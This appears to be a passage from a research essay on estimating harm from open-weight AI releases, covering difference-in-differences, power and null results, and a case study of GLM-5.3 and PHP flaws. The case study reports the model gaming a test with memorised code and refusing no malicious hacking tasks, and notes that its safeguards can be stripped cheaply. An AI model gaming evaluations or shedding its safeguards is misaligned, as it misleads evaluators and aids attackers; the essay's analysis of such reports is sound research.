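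Using the test to decide which studies to trust can make the bias worse. If there is a drift, the data that pass tend to be those in which random error has hidden it. The earlier and later estimates are measured against the same reference month, so the error that hides the drift often also pushes the later estimate further from the truth. Roth found that this increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48%, and the bias in the first period's effect by up to 103%. Researchers should therefore publish the plot whatever it looks like, and state the smallest drift they could reliably have detected.

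**Limits on how far trends may differ.** *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the assumption of parallel trends with a limit on how far the trends may differ. One version assumes that, each month after the release, factors unrelated to the model shift the gap between the groups by at most M̄ ("M-bar") times the largest monthly shift before the release.

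Suppose the largest shift before the release was 2 percentage points, and the estimated effect over the first three months averages 10%. With M̄ = 1, unrelated changes could move the gap by up to 2, 4 and 6 points in those months, or 4 on average, so the true effect is between 6% and 14%. With M̄ = 2 it is between 2% and 18%, and at M̄ = 2.5 the range includes zero. The published method widens these ranges because researchers can only estimate the earlier shifts.

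Another version assumes that the groups were drifting apart steadily and limits how much the rate of drift can change. It suits slow changes, such as growth in internet use, while the version with M̄ suits sudden shocks of the kind closed releases may cause. Those releases now come faster and bring quicker improvement, so later shocks may have been larger than earlier ones. A finding that holds only up to M̄ = 1, which assumes they were no larger, should therefore convince few people.

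**False release dates.** Researchers can also pretend the release happened earlier, discard the data from after the real date, and run the analysis again. If they often find "effects" of 10% on dates when nothing happened, a 10% effect on the real date is weak evidence that the release caused it. They should avoid false dates close to other major releases, which may have had real effects. Tests of nearby false dates also reuse many of the same months, so 20 false dates in two years of data provide much less evidence than 20 independent trials.

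### When there are only a few groups

A study with thousands of observations may still have only one exposed group. The Stack Overflow study had 1,150 weekly observations from five websites, only one of which was exposed. Adding weeks or comparison websites would not average out other events that affected the exposed website.

Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, show how to measure the uncertainty in such cases. The estimate combines the true effect with the effect of anything else that happened to the exposed group. The comparison groups can't be used to identify those other influences, but the changes in their outcomes show how large such effects usually are. In one example, about scholarships that American states introduced, the estimated effect was 0.08. Among states without the policy, 90% of the corresponding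 changes were between −0.11 and 0.09. A change of 0.08 was therefore not unusual, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.19.

Suppose a new open-weight model adds support for one language, and fraud against its speakers then rises by 12% relative to 19 comparison languages. The researchers can treat each of the 19 as the exposed language in turn. If three of them show relative rises of more than 12%, then four of the 20 languages had a rise at least that large. The probability of a rise that large by chance is about 20%, too high to attribute the rise to the model.

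This method needs many comparison groups. With only five websites, Stack Overflow has a one-in-five chance of showing the largest fall by luck. The groups' outcomes must also fluctuate to a similar degree. Fraud counts fluctuate by larger percentages in a language with 300,000 speakers than in one with 30 million, so researchers must adjust for size or compare languages of similar size.

### When releases come at different times

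Open-weight models don't learn every language or task at once, so a study of several releases might have some groups that become exposed in January, others in June, and others not at all. Many researchers would put them all into one regression with a single β. In *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed that in the standard linear version, this β is a weighted average of the estimates from every comparison between two groups. Some of these comparisons use already exposed groups as controls, which biases β if the effect of exposure is still growing.

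*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the problem, illustrates it with two groups and three periods. In an invented example with the same structure, both languages would have 100 frauds in every period without open-weight models.

| Frauds (invented) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language exposed from period 2 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
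| Language exposed from period 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Between periods 1 and 2, frauds rise by 10 in the first language and stay level in the second, which correctly gives an effect of +10. Between periods 2 and 3, the regression uses the first language as the comparison group. Frauds rise by 10 in the newly exposed language but by 40 in the first, so this comparison gives −30. Averaging the two gives an estimate of −10, which implies that open-weight models prevent 10 frauds, although they caused frauds in both languages.

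These faulty comparisons can carry substantial weight. In a study of American minimum wages, *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) found that they made up about 20% of the total weight. The average effect was −0.006 in these comparisons and +0.006 in comparisons with states that had not raised their minimum wages.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, solve the problem by estimating a separate effect for each set of groups that became exposed together, in each later period:

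Effect = (exposed groups' change since the period before exposure) − (change over the same time in groups not yet exposed)

Researchers can then average these effects, for example by the number of months since exposure. In the invented example, the method gives the correct effect of 10 for the first language in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3 because no unexposed language remains. If a third language had stayed at 100 throughout, the method would also give the effects of 50 and 10 in period 3. To work in percentages, researchers would compare ratios instead of subtracting.

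The method assumes that once a group is exposed, it stays exposed. This fits open-weight models well, because nobody can recall them. The method also assumes parallel trends. Callaway and Sant'Anna used it to show that higher minimum wages reduced teenage employment, but they also found signs that the trends had not been parallel, and they advised caution.

A study of one release, where all the exposed groups become exposed on the same date, doesn't have this problem if no comparison group was already exposed. For example, a language that open-weight models learned a year earlier is a poor comparison, because fraud against its speakers may still be rising as a result.

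### When another design would do better

Sometimes a shock, such as a recession in the country where most speakers of a language live, affects every kind of crime in the exposed group. *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data* (2018) describes how researchers can correct for this with a second control group, a method called triple difference. For example, they could compare fraud by written message with the theft of bank cards, which a language model can't carry out.

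| Monthly cases (invented) | Before the release | After the release | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message fraud, exposed language | 100 | 132 | 1.32 |
| Message fraud, comparison language | 100 | 110 | 1.10 |
| Card theft, exposed language | 200 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Card theft, comparison language | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is a 20% increase in message fraud (1.32 ÷ 1.10). But card theft also rose by 10% more among speakers of the exposed language, and adjusting for this reduces the estimate to 9% (1.20 ÷ 1.10). This adjustment assumes that the recession raised both crimes by the same percentage and that the release didn't affect card theft. It also combines four uncertain changes instead of two, so the result is less precise.

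**Synthetic control.** If no single comparison group followed the same trend as the exposed group before the release, a weighted average of several groups may have. Suppose fraud was rising by 3 cases a month in the exposed language, by 5 in comparison language A and by none in comparison language B. An average with 60% of the weight on A and 40% on B also rises by 3 a month, so researchers can use it to predict what would have happened without the release. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) combines this method with difference-in-differences by measuring how much the gap between the actual and predicted figures changed after the event, which removes any constant error in the prediction.

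A synthetic control compares the exposed group with a weighted mixture of comparison groups, chosen to match the exposed group's outcomes before the release. The method works best with one exposed group, many comparison groups and a long baseline. It assumes that the mixture would have kept matching the exposed group if the model had not been released, and that the release didn't affect the comparison groups. With 30 comparison languages and only ten months of baseline data, researchers could find a mixture that fits the past perfectly by matching random fluctuations, and it would predict the future badly.

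When a release exposes everyone at once, researchers may have to use an **interrupted time series**, which extends the earlier trend and seasonal pattern past the release date and compares the actual figures with that prediction. The Stack Overflow study did this for individual programming languages because the other websites labelled their posts differently. On Stack Overflow as a whole, weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year. At that rate, they would have fallen by about 3,500 in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, but they fell by about 20,000.

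This design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event and that nothing else changed it at the same time. It suits sudden events, such as police seizures of attack-for-hire websites, when there are frequent, reliable counts of the outcome. It is a poor choice for most open-weight releases, which have gradual effects and often come within weeks of closed releases.

### A protocol for a study of message fraud

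A feasible study could test whether the arrival of open-weight models that write a language well increases fraud against its speakers. The comparison is with a scenario in which all such models arrive later, so the study concerns the whole class of models rather than one developer's decision. All the numbers in this design are illustrative.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Exposed group | Speakers of five languages in which the new model is the first open-weight model to pass a writing test |
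| Comparison group | Speakers of 20 languages in which no open-weight model has yet passed |
| Outcome | Monthly frauds that began with a written message, per 100,000 bank customers, whether or not AI was involved |
| Baseline | The 18 months before the model's announcement or first hosted access, whichever came earlier |
| Period after the release | Nine months from publication of the weights |
| Main estimate | The average percentage effect over the nine months, from the Poisson model |
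| Smallest effect that matters | 10%, set in advance |

Native speakers would judge the writing test without knowing which model wrote each text. In each of the 25 languages, at least one closed model must have passed the test before the baseline began, so that closed models don't first become fluent during the study. Only smaller languages are likely to qualify, and if too few do, the researchers should not go ahead. A comparison language leaves the study when a developer announces an open-weight model that passes the test in that language.

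The researchers would count frauds using the claims records of a fixed set of banks, and group them by the language each customer uses with the bank. They would date each fraud by the first payment, not the complaint, and wait several months after the study period ends for late claims. They would publish the whole plan before seeing any claims from after the announcement.

They would then carry out these checks, whatever the main result:

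1. Plot the monthly estimates and report the smallest steady drift that the baseline could reveal with 80% probability.
2. Recalculate the effect with M̄ set to 1 and to 2.
3. Test false release dates at months 7, 10 and 13 of the baseline.
4. Repeat the analysis for other choices of five "exposed" languages out of the 25, of which there are 53,130, and count how often the estimate is at least as large as the real one.
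5. Repeat it for stolen bank cards, as a negative control and for a triple difference.
6. Leave out each exposed language in turn, in case one of them produces the whole result.
7. Compare languages that the same gangs are known to target with those they are not, to look for gangs moving between languages.

The researchers should also decide in advance how to interpret the possible results. Each range in the table includes both statistical uncertainty and the allowance for M̄ = 1.

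| Result (invented) | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Message fraud rises by 20% (range 11% to 29%), card theft doesn't change, and fewer than 5% of the other choices of languages give as large a rise | Strong evidence of harm, especially if the range stays above zero with M̄ = 2 |
| Message fraud rises by 2% (range −5% to 8%) | Evidence against an effect of 10% or more in the first nine months, but not against a smaller or later one |
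| Message fraud rises by 12% (range −6% to 30%) | Inconclusive, since the data fit both no effect and a large one |
| Message fraud and card theft both rise by 20% | No evidence of harm from the model, because something else probably raised both |
| Message fraud starts rising several months before the announcement | The trends were probably not parallel, so the main estimate is unreliable |
| Message fraud rises in the exposed languages and falls only in languages the same gangs target | Gangs have probably changed targets, so the researchers should re-estimate the effect without those comparison languages and subtract the frauds that moved from the total |

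## Working out how large an effect could be seen

In the fraud study, a range from −6% to 30% would be inconclusive. Researchers can often foresee such a result before collecting data by calculating the study's minimum detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* defines this as the smallest true effect that has a given probability of producing a statistically significant estimate. That probability is called the study's power, and most researchers aim for 80%.

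A study can find no significant change even when a release has had an important effect. For example, a study that can reliably detect only rises of 50% or more in attacks will usually find no significant change after a release that raises them by 20%.

### The calculation

Suppose there are 100 incidents a month on average, and researchers have data for 12 months before a release and 6 months after it. They would expect 1,200 incidents before the release and, if nothing changes, 600 after it.

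1. Find the standard error, which measures how far random variation typically moves an estimate. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of the change, on the logarithmic scale, is then √(1/1,200 + 1/600) = 0.05.
2. Multiply it by 2.8. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would fall short. For 80% of them to pass, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.
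3. Convert the result to a percentage: exp(2.8 × 0.05) − 1 ≈ 15%.

Real counts vary more than this, because one gang can attack dozens of companies in a single campaign. If the variance is five times the mean, the standard error grows by a factor of √5 and the smallest detectable rise is about 37%. The general formula for one series is:

Smallest detectable rise = exp(2.8 × √(V × (1/B + 1/A))) − 1

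B and A are the expected numbers of incidents before and after the release if it has no effect, and V is the variance divided by the mean. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the equivalent formula for comparing two averages, which also uses the factor of 2.8. A comparison group has its own random variation, so its 1/B and 1/A go inside the brackets too.

| Design (invented figures) | Standard error | Smallest detectable rise |
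|---|---|---|
| One series, Poisson counts | 0.050 | 15% |
| One series, variance five times the mean | 0.112 | 37% |
| The same series with an equally noisy comparison group of the same size | 0.158 | 56% |

The lower figure, 37%, is valid only if nothing except the release changed the count. The 56% assumes that the two groups fluctuate independently. If they share half of their variation, because the same holidays and crime waves affect both, subtraction removes the shared half and the smallest detectable rise returns to 37%. A well-chosen comparison group can therefore reduce bias without losing precision.

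An estimate can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. With the comparison group, any estimated rise above 36% is significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on language models used as judges, reports one estimate of 0.214 standard deviations. That is just under the minimum detectable effect of 0.222, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

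Significant results from weak studies also tend to overstate the effect. If a release really raised incidents by 10%, the study with the comparison group would have about a 9% chance of a significant result, and any significant rise it found would be more than three times the true size.

### When one month resembles the last

Crime waves often last longer than a month, so high counts tend to follow high counts, and each extra month adds less new information. If, on average, half of a month's deviation from normal carries over to the next, the smallest detectable rise goes from 37% to about 60% in the single series, and from 56% to about 94% with the comparison group.

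Ignoring this correlation makes the standard errors far too small, as *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) warns. In the invented example, researchers who ignored it would find a statistically significant effect of a harmless release about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, used simulated difference-in-differences studies to measure how much power is lost when successive periods are correlated. With 500 units (such as companies) and a fairly small effect, power was 92% with no correlation, 76% at a correlation of 0.5 and 70% at 0.7. Researchers can plan for this loss if they know the correlation, but a short baseline gives a poor estimate of it. With five periods before the event, a true correlation of 0.3 was estimated at about −0.12, and a standard correction raised the estimate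 only to 0.13. In one design, researchers who used the uncorrected estimate would have expected 93% power but achieved 80%.

Lengthening a series can reduce the smallest detectable effect only modestly. In *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, Linden (2025) simulated single series with random noise of about 10% of the starting level. At a correlation of 0.5, reaching 80% power required a sudden rise of 30% with 20 periods and 25% with 50. Studies of ten periods gave unreliable results. The required rises are large partly because the analysis also had to estimate the trends before and after the event.

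For a real study, simulation is usually safer than the short formula. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, offer free software that generates many artificial series with a known effect and counts how often the analysis detects the effect. They note that few published studies of a single series discuss power.

### Dilution

Counting every incident, whether or not AI was involved, dilutes the effect:

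Rise in the total = AI-enabled share × rise in AI-enabled incidents

If AI-enabled incidents are 5% of the total and a release doubles them, the total rises by 5%. With fivefold variance and a "before" period twice as long as the "after" period, the number of incidents needed after the release is:

A = 5 × 1.5 × (2.8 ÷ log 1.05)² ≈ 24,700

At 100 incidents a month, collecting enough incidents after the release would take about 20 years, and the baseline would have to cover the 40 years before the release. The number of incidents needed grows with the square of the dilution, so halving the AI-enabled share to 2.5% would roughly quadruple it.

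With only the original 18 months of data, AI-enabled incidents would have to rise from 5 a month to about 42 for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the increase in a single series. If a release tripled AI-enabled incidents to 15 a month, the increase would probably go undetected in the total.

American fraud figures suggest that 5% is not too pessimistic. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 referred to AI, or about 2.2%. The true share may be higher, since victims often can't tell whether AI was used. These complaints accounted for about 4% of the money lost, but losses are a noisier measure than complaints because a few very large thefts can dominate a month's total.

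With about 84,000 complaints a month, background growth is a bigger obstacle than random variation. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, so the total grew by 17% in a year. At that pace, the monthly average for any six months would be about 13% above the average for the preceding twelve, even if no new model were released. If the complaints that refer to AI doubled, the total would rise by 2.2%. To detect that increase, researchers would have to predict the background growth very accurately, and more complaints would not help them do that.

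### Making smaller effects visible

Researchers can reduce dilution by counting a narrower type of incident. Suppose one type accounts for 10 of the 100 monthly incidents, and 4 of those 10 are AI-enabled. If a release doubles the AI-enabled incidents, the count for this type rises by 40%. Detecting that rise takes about 520 incidents after the release, or a little over four years, if the variance is still five times the mean. If the counts are close to Poisson, as they may be for a small category, it takes about ten months. But the result applies only to that type of incident, and it will overstate the total harm if offenders have switched to it from another type.

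More detailed records can reduce the noise if they let researchers account for holidays and large criminal campaigns. If that cut the variance from five times the mean to twice the mean, the smallest detectable rise in a single series would fall from 37% to 22%. Splitting six months into 26 weeks does little on its own, because it doesn't add any incidents.

Detailed records have more gaps, however, because some companies stop reporting. Ghose Chowdhury found that losing 30% of observations at random typically reduced power by 8 to 11 percentage points. The problem is worse if exposed companies tend to leave the study after being attacked. The effect then looks smaller than it is in the remaining data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct that.

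Pooling several releases also makes the estimate more precise. Four releases, each with its own data of the same size, would lower the smallest detectable rise from 56% to about 25%. But averaging across releases could hide the effect of a harmful recent model if the older ones were weaker. Four releases a month apart share most of their "after" periods, so they provide much less information than four separate experiments.

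### Reporting a null result

Many researchers treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) re-examined 135 claims of no effect from 81 articles in top economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind those claims failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was negligible.

Reporting a confidence interval avoids this mistake because it shows which effects are still compatible with the data. Suppose the study with the comparison group estimates a 4% rise, with a 95% interval from −24% to +42%. The release might have prevented as many as 24 incidents a month or caused as many as 42. A much larger study with the same estimate might have an interval from −1% to +9%. Neither result is significant, but only the larger study rules out a rise of 10%. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026) calls a null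 result "bounded" if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, and "vacuous" if it doesn't.

To tell the two apart, researchers need a threshold for the smallest harm that matters. Tan recommends stating it before the results, in the units people use to make the decision. Here a 10% rise would mean ten extra incidents a month, so a six-month delay would prevent 60. Someone has to judge whether preventing 60 incidents outweighs the drawbacks of a delay. Tan argues that reading "not significant" as "no effect" also sets a threshold, at whatever point the interval happens to end. This is a reply to the possible objection that any threshold is arbitrary.

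An equivalence test checks the result against the threshold. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that the usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the thresholds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. In the larger study, the interval runs from about 0% to +8%, which passes with thresholds of either ±10% or ±9%. In the smaller study, the interval runs from −20% to +35%, which fails.

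An interval from −20% to +8% for the release's effect on harm rules out a 10% rise but not a substantial fall. Researchers could then conclude that the release caused no important increase in harm, but not that it had no effect.

The test is much less informative if researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results, because they can always choose one just outside the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* handles this well by calculating the smallest margin each null result would pass and warning that these margins show only which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining effects are negligible. The paper classes a result with a very wide margin as inconclusive rather than null.

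A trial of AI assistance in biology shows that even a careful experiment can produce too little information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and measured how many completed three laboratory tasks that model the core steps of making a virus. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI and 4 of 77 with it.

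The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues write in their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but this result alone can't support a claim that strong, because a doubling is well within the interval. They acknowledge that the low success rates limit what the trial can show. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the study, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

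### How two readers should update

People who disagreed about a release beforehand can still disagree after reading the same study, but the evidence should move them by the same factor. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, gives the rule:

Prior odds × Bayes factor = posterior odds

The Bayes factor is how many times as probable the result is under one hypothesis as under another. Suppose the study with the comparison group finds no significant change. The chance of that result was 95% if the release had no effect, and 20% if it raised incidents by 56%, because the study had 80% power to detect a rise of that size. The result is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as probable if the release had no effect as it is if the release raised incidents by 56%.

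For a reader who thought such a rise was 80% likely, the Bayes factor of 4.75 lowers the odds of harm from 4 to 4 ÷ 4.75 ≈ 0.84, a probability of 46%. For a 10% rise, the Bayes factor is only about 1.05, because the study would probably not have detected a rise that small.

| Probability that the release was harmful (invented) | Worried reader | Unworried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 80% | 20% |
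| After the null result, if "harmful" means a 56% rise | 46% | 5% |
| After the null result, if "harmful" means a 10% rise | 79% | 19% |

Both readers should become much less worried about a large rise, but neither should change their mind about a small one. They can learn more from the estimate itself than from the label "not significant". An estimate of 4% is about 25 times more probable if the release had no effect than if it caused a 56% rise, so it would reduce the two readers' probabilities of a 56% rise to 14% and 1%. Even the exact estimate is almost no evidence against a 10% rise.

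Abadie (2018) argues in *On Statistical Non-Significance* that a null result is often more informative than a significant one when the data set is large and few people believed that the effect was exactly zero. A significant result then adds little to what people already expected, while a null result shows that the effect must be small.

None of these methods can measure how a release affects very rare catastrophes, such as a pandemic expected less than once a century, because no feasible study would include enough of them.

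## A worked case: GLM-5.3 and the software flaws of October 2026

Less than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, the software behind much of the web. Lambert had cited the calm first month after the release as evidence that it changed little. A reader could take the October emergency as evidence of the opposite, that the release did great damage after a short delay.

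The order of events matters for both arguments. The PHP dates below come mainly from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), and the date of the first recorded attack from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | | The security firm Calif begins an audit |
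| 11 August | | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model and lets selected partners test it | |
| 24 August | | The security firm Wiz reports another way to exploit the flaw |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment | |
| Early October | Lambert argues that little has changed | |
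| 17 October | | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | | The PHP project releases repairs |
| 30 October | Lambert reconsiders | |

### What the tests found

Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's skill at hacking from the start. The company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known security flaws, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). Such scores are weak evidence of how many new flaws a model will find. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (noze, 2026) points out that in the paper that introduced CyberGym, manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

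Anthropic's main test was closer to a real attack. A model had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a complete, working exploit. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reproduces a table of Anthropic's results, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

In a second test, of 100 tasks on other software, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that the newer models had crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes are weak evidence for that. If it were no better than GLM-5.2 and the two models had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would still get all four about 6% of the time.

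Other testers also saw a large improvement, though. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

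Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 got some correct answers with help from code it remembered from training, which is a reason to discount those scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which researchers planted flaws in open-source code. Remembered code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. An attacker using the model to look for an unknown flaw in software it had not seen in training would not get that help.

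GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5, which was better at building exploits.

The clearest difference was in safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and the simple bypass techniques that worked on it in Anthropic's tests failed on safeguarded Claude models. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. But screening and monitoring work only when people use the model through a service that applies them. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says that people who host open-weight models can get round the safeguards, however well those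 resist bypass attempts. Vonk puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Stronger refusals would therefore have hindered unskilled users more than a well-organised gang.

All of these testers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had staked its reputation on restricting Mythos. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China in AI, and Irregular's business depends on demand for security research. Z.ai also gains from high scores. According to CAISI, the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January at a valuation of $7 billion and planned to raise more money in Shanghai. Since both Z.ai and its rivals rate the model highly, its ability is not seriously in doubt. They disagree about whether Z.ai should have published it. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, not just a few closed companies.

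### Lambert's argument and the case against it

In early October, Lambert accused those who warned about open models of exaggerating, but credited them with making a prediction that could be proved wrong. As Lambert understood it, they expected current open-weight models to cripple the world's computer systems and cause harm on a new scale. Neither had happened since GLM-5.3's release, so Lambert inferred that the world could also have coped with an open-weight Mythos in April.

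The inference about April is the weakest part of the argument. Between April and the end of August, defenders with early access to Mythos found and reported flaws. Criminals who had it in April would have attacked software that lacked the resulting repairs, so even a harmless release in August would not show that an April release would have been harmless.

The PHP Foundation's account gives Lambert some support on this point. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, yet it says the full danger became clear only with the reports that began on 11 August. If the defenders' scan did not reveal the full danger, criminals with the same model might have missed it too. But PHP is only one project, and criminals could have tried many times.

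Lambert also had a professional stake in the outcome. Open models are the main subject of Lambert's newsletter and of the adoption data Lambert compiles with Brand, so restrictions on them would damage a field Lambert works in.

The opposing forecasts varied in strength. Anthropic wrote in April that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". It gave no date and said only what could happen, so a quiet September does little to contradict it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went further. He expected Mythos to give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and he expected that the result "would be chaos". Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning one of the more reasonable ones, and says the chaos has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

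Saxe explains how harm might grow without a single spectacular event. Most cybercriminals aren't held back by any one task, so a model that is very good at one thing might not help them much, but an AI agent that helps with many tasks could. One person could direct a team of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, all running on private machines where no AI company can see them. If Saxe is right, each gang would gradually attack more victims as it rebuilt its methods around the model, so statistics for the first month would look much the same as if the release had no effect.

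Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", though they acknowledge that defenders benefit too. Their conclusion is about what attackers are able to do, so counts of harm from September can neither confirm nor refute it.

By 30 October, the PHP and GitLab flaws had made Lambert more cautious. Lambert still expected people to muddle through, and took a *Wall Street Journal* report of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working. Lambert also stressed that an attacker has much to do after finding a flaw. Staff at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from people who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit it.

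Lambert mainly took back the word "fine". Lambert should have said what it meant, and now doubted that it suited the expensive change that companies seemed likely to be forced to make in how they maintain software. Nobody can test a forecast that the world will be "more or less fine". If hundreds of websites went offline for a day, people who agree with Lambert could describe it as a manageable disruption, while people who disagree could call it the severe fallout that Anthropic predicted. Both sides could have checked a forecast that, say, confirmed break-ins would rise by less than 20% by the end of the year.

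### Who found the October flaws

GLM-5.3's weights did not lead to the discovery of the PHP flaws. The PHP Foundation traces the discovery of the better documented flaw to 2024, when outside auditors examined PHP. A developer working for the Foundation noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem that the auditors had reported. Some accounts wrongly suggest that the auditors found it.

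At that time nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. Each possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the PHP security team could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months. In its post, the Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. The post also asks for money for security work, so the Foundation has an interest in how people see the episode, but it would gain little by inventing a failure of its own.

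Calif's audit in July was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Wiz's report followed on 24 August, four days before the weights came out, so publishing them can't have led to any of these reports.

The finders also used other models. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, names them as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both closed, and Mowshowitz also names Sol. The Foundation's account confirms the organisations and dates but doesn't name Calif's or Wiz's model. Silcock is a programmer who disclaims security expertise, and both OpenAI and Google, which owns Wiz, benefit when their models get credit for finding flaws. The argument relies only on the dates, so it doesn't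 depend on which models were used.

Besides the PHP case, Silcock lists October flaws in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code, and in several other widely used products. The PHP chronology doesn't show how people discovered those flaws. Before counting the GitLab flaws for or against GLM-5.3, a researcher would need to find out who reported them, when those people started looking and which model, if any, they used.

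GLM-5.3 could still have made the PHP emergency worse. The PHP project took 71 days after Calif's report to release a fix, and for the last 54 of those days anyone could download GLM-5.3 and look for the same flaw. Once the flaw's existence became known, attackers could also have used the model to work out the details. Silcock writes that AI models can now quickly turn a vague description of a flaw, or the code that fixes it, into a working attack. If the release caused harm in October, it was probably by helping people exploit flaws that others had found.

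### Flaws found, flaws exploited and damage done

The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of harm, because a rise may mean that defenders are working harder. The PHP security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October, and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Z.ai keeps a public list of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Treating each reported flaw as harm would count this search against the release, even where it led to repairs.

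Fewer flaws lead to attacks, and the evidence about those attacks is disputed. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the repairs came out and three days before the leak. Silcock likewise says that attackers were using the flaws by the time the repairs came out. But Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, rejects the reports of attacks that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited to justify releasing repairs before the agreed time. Chainguard had an incentive to believe those reports, since they made its early release look responsible.

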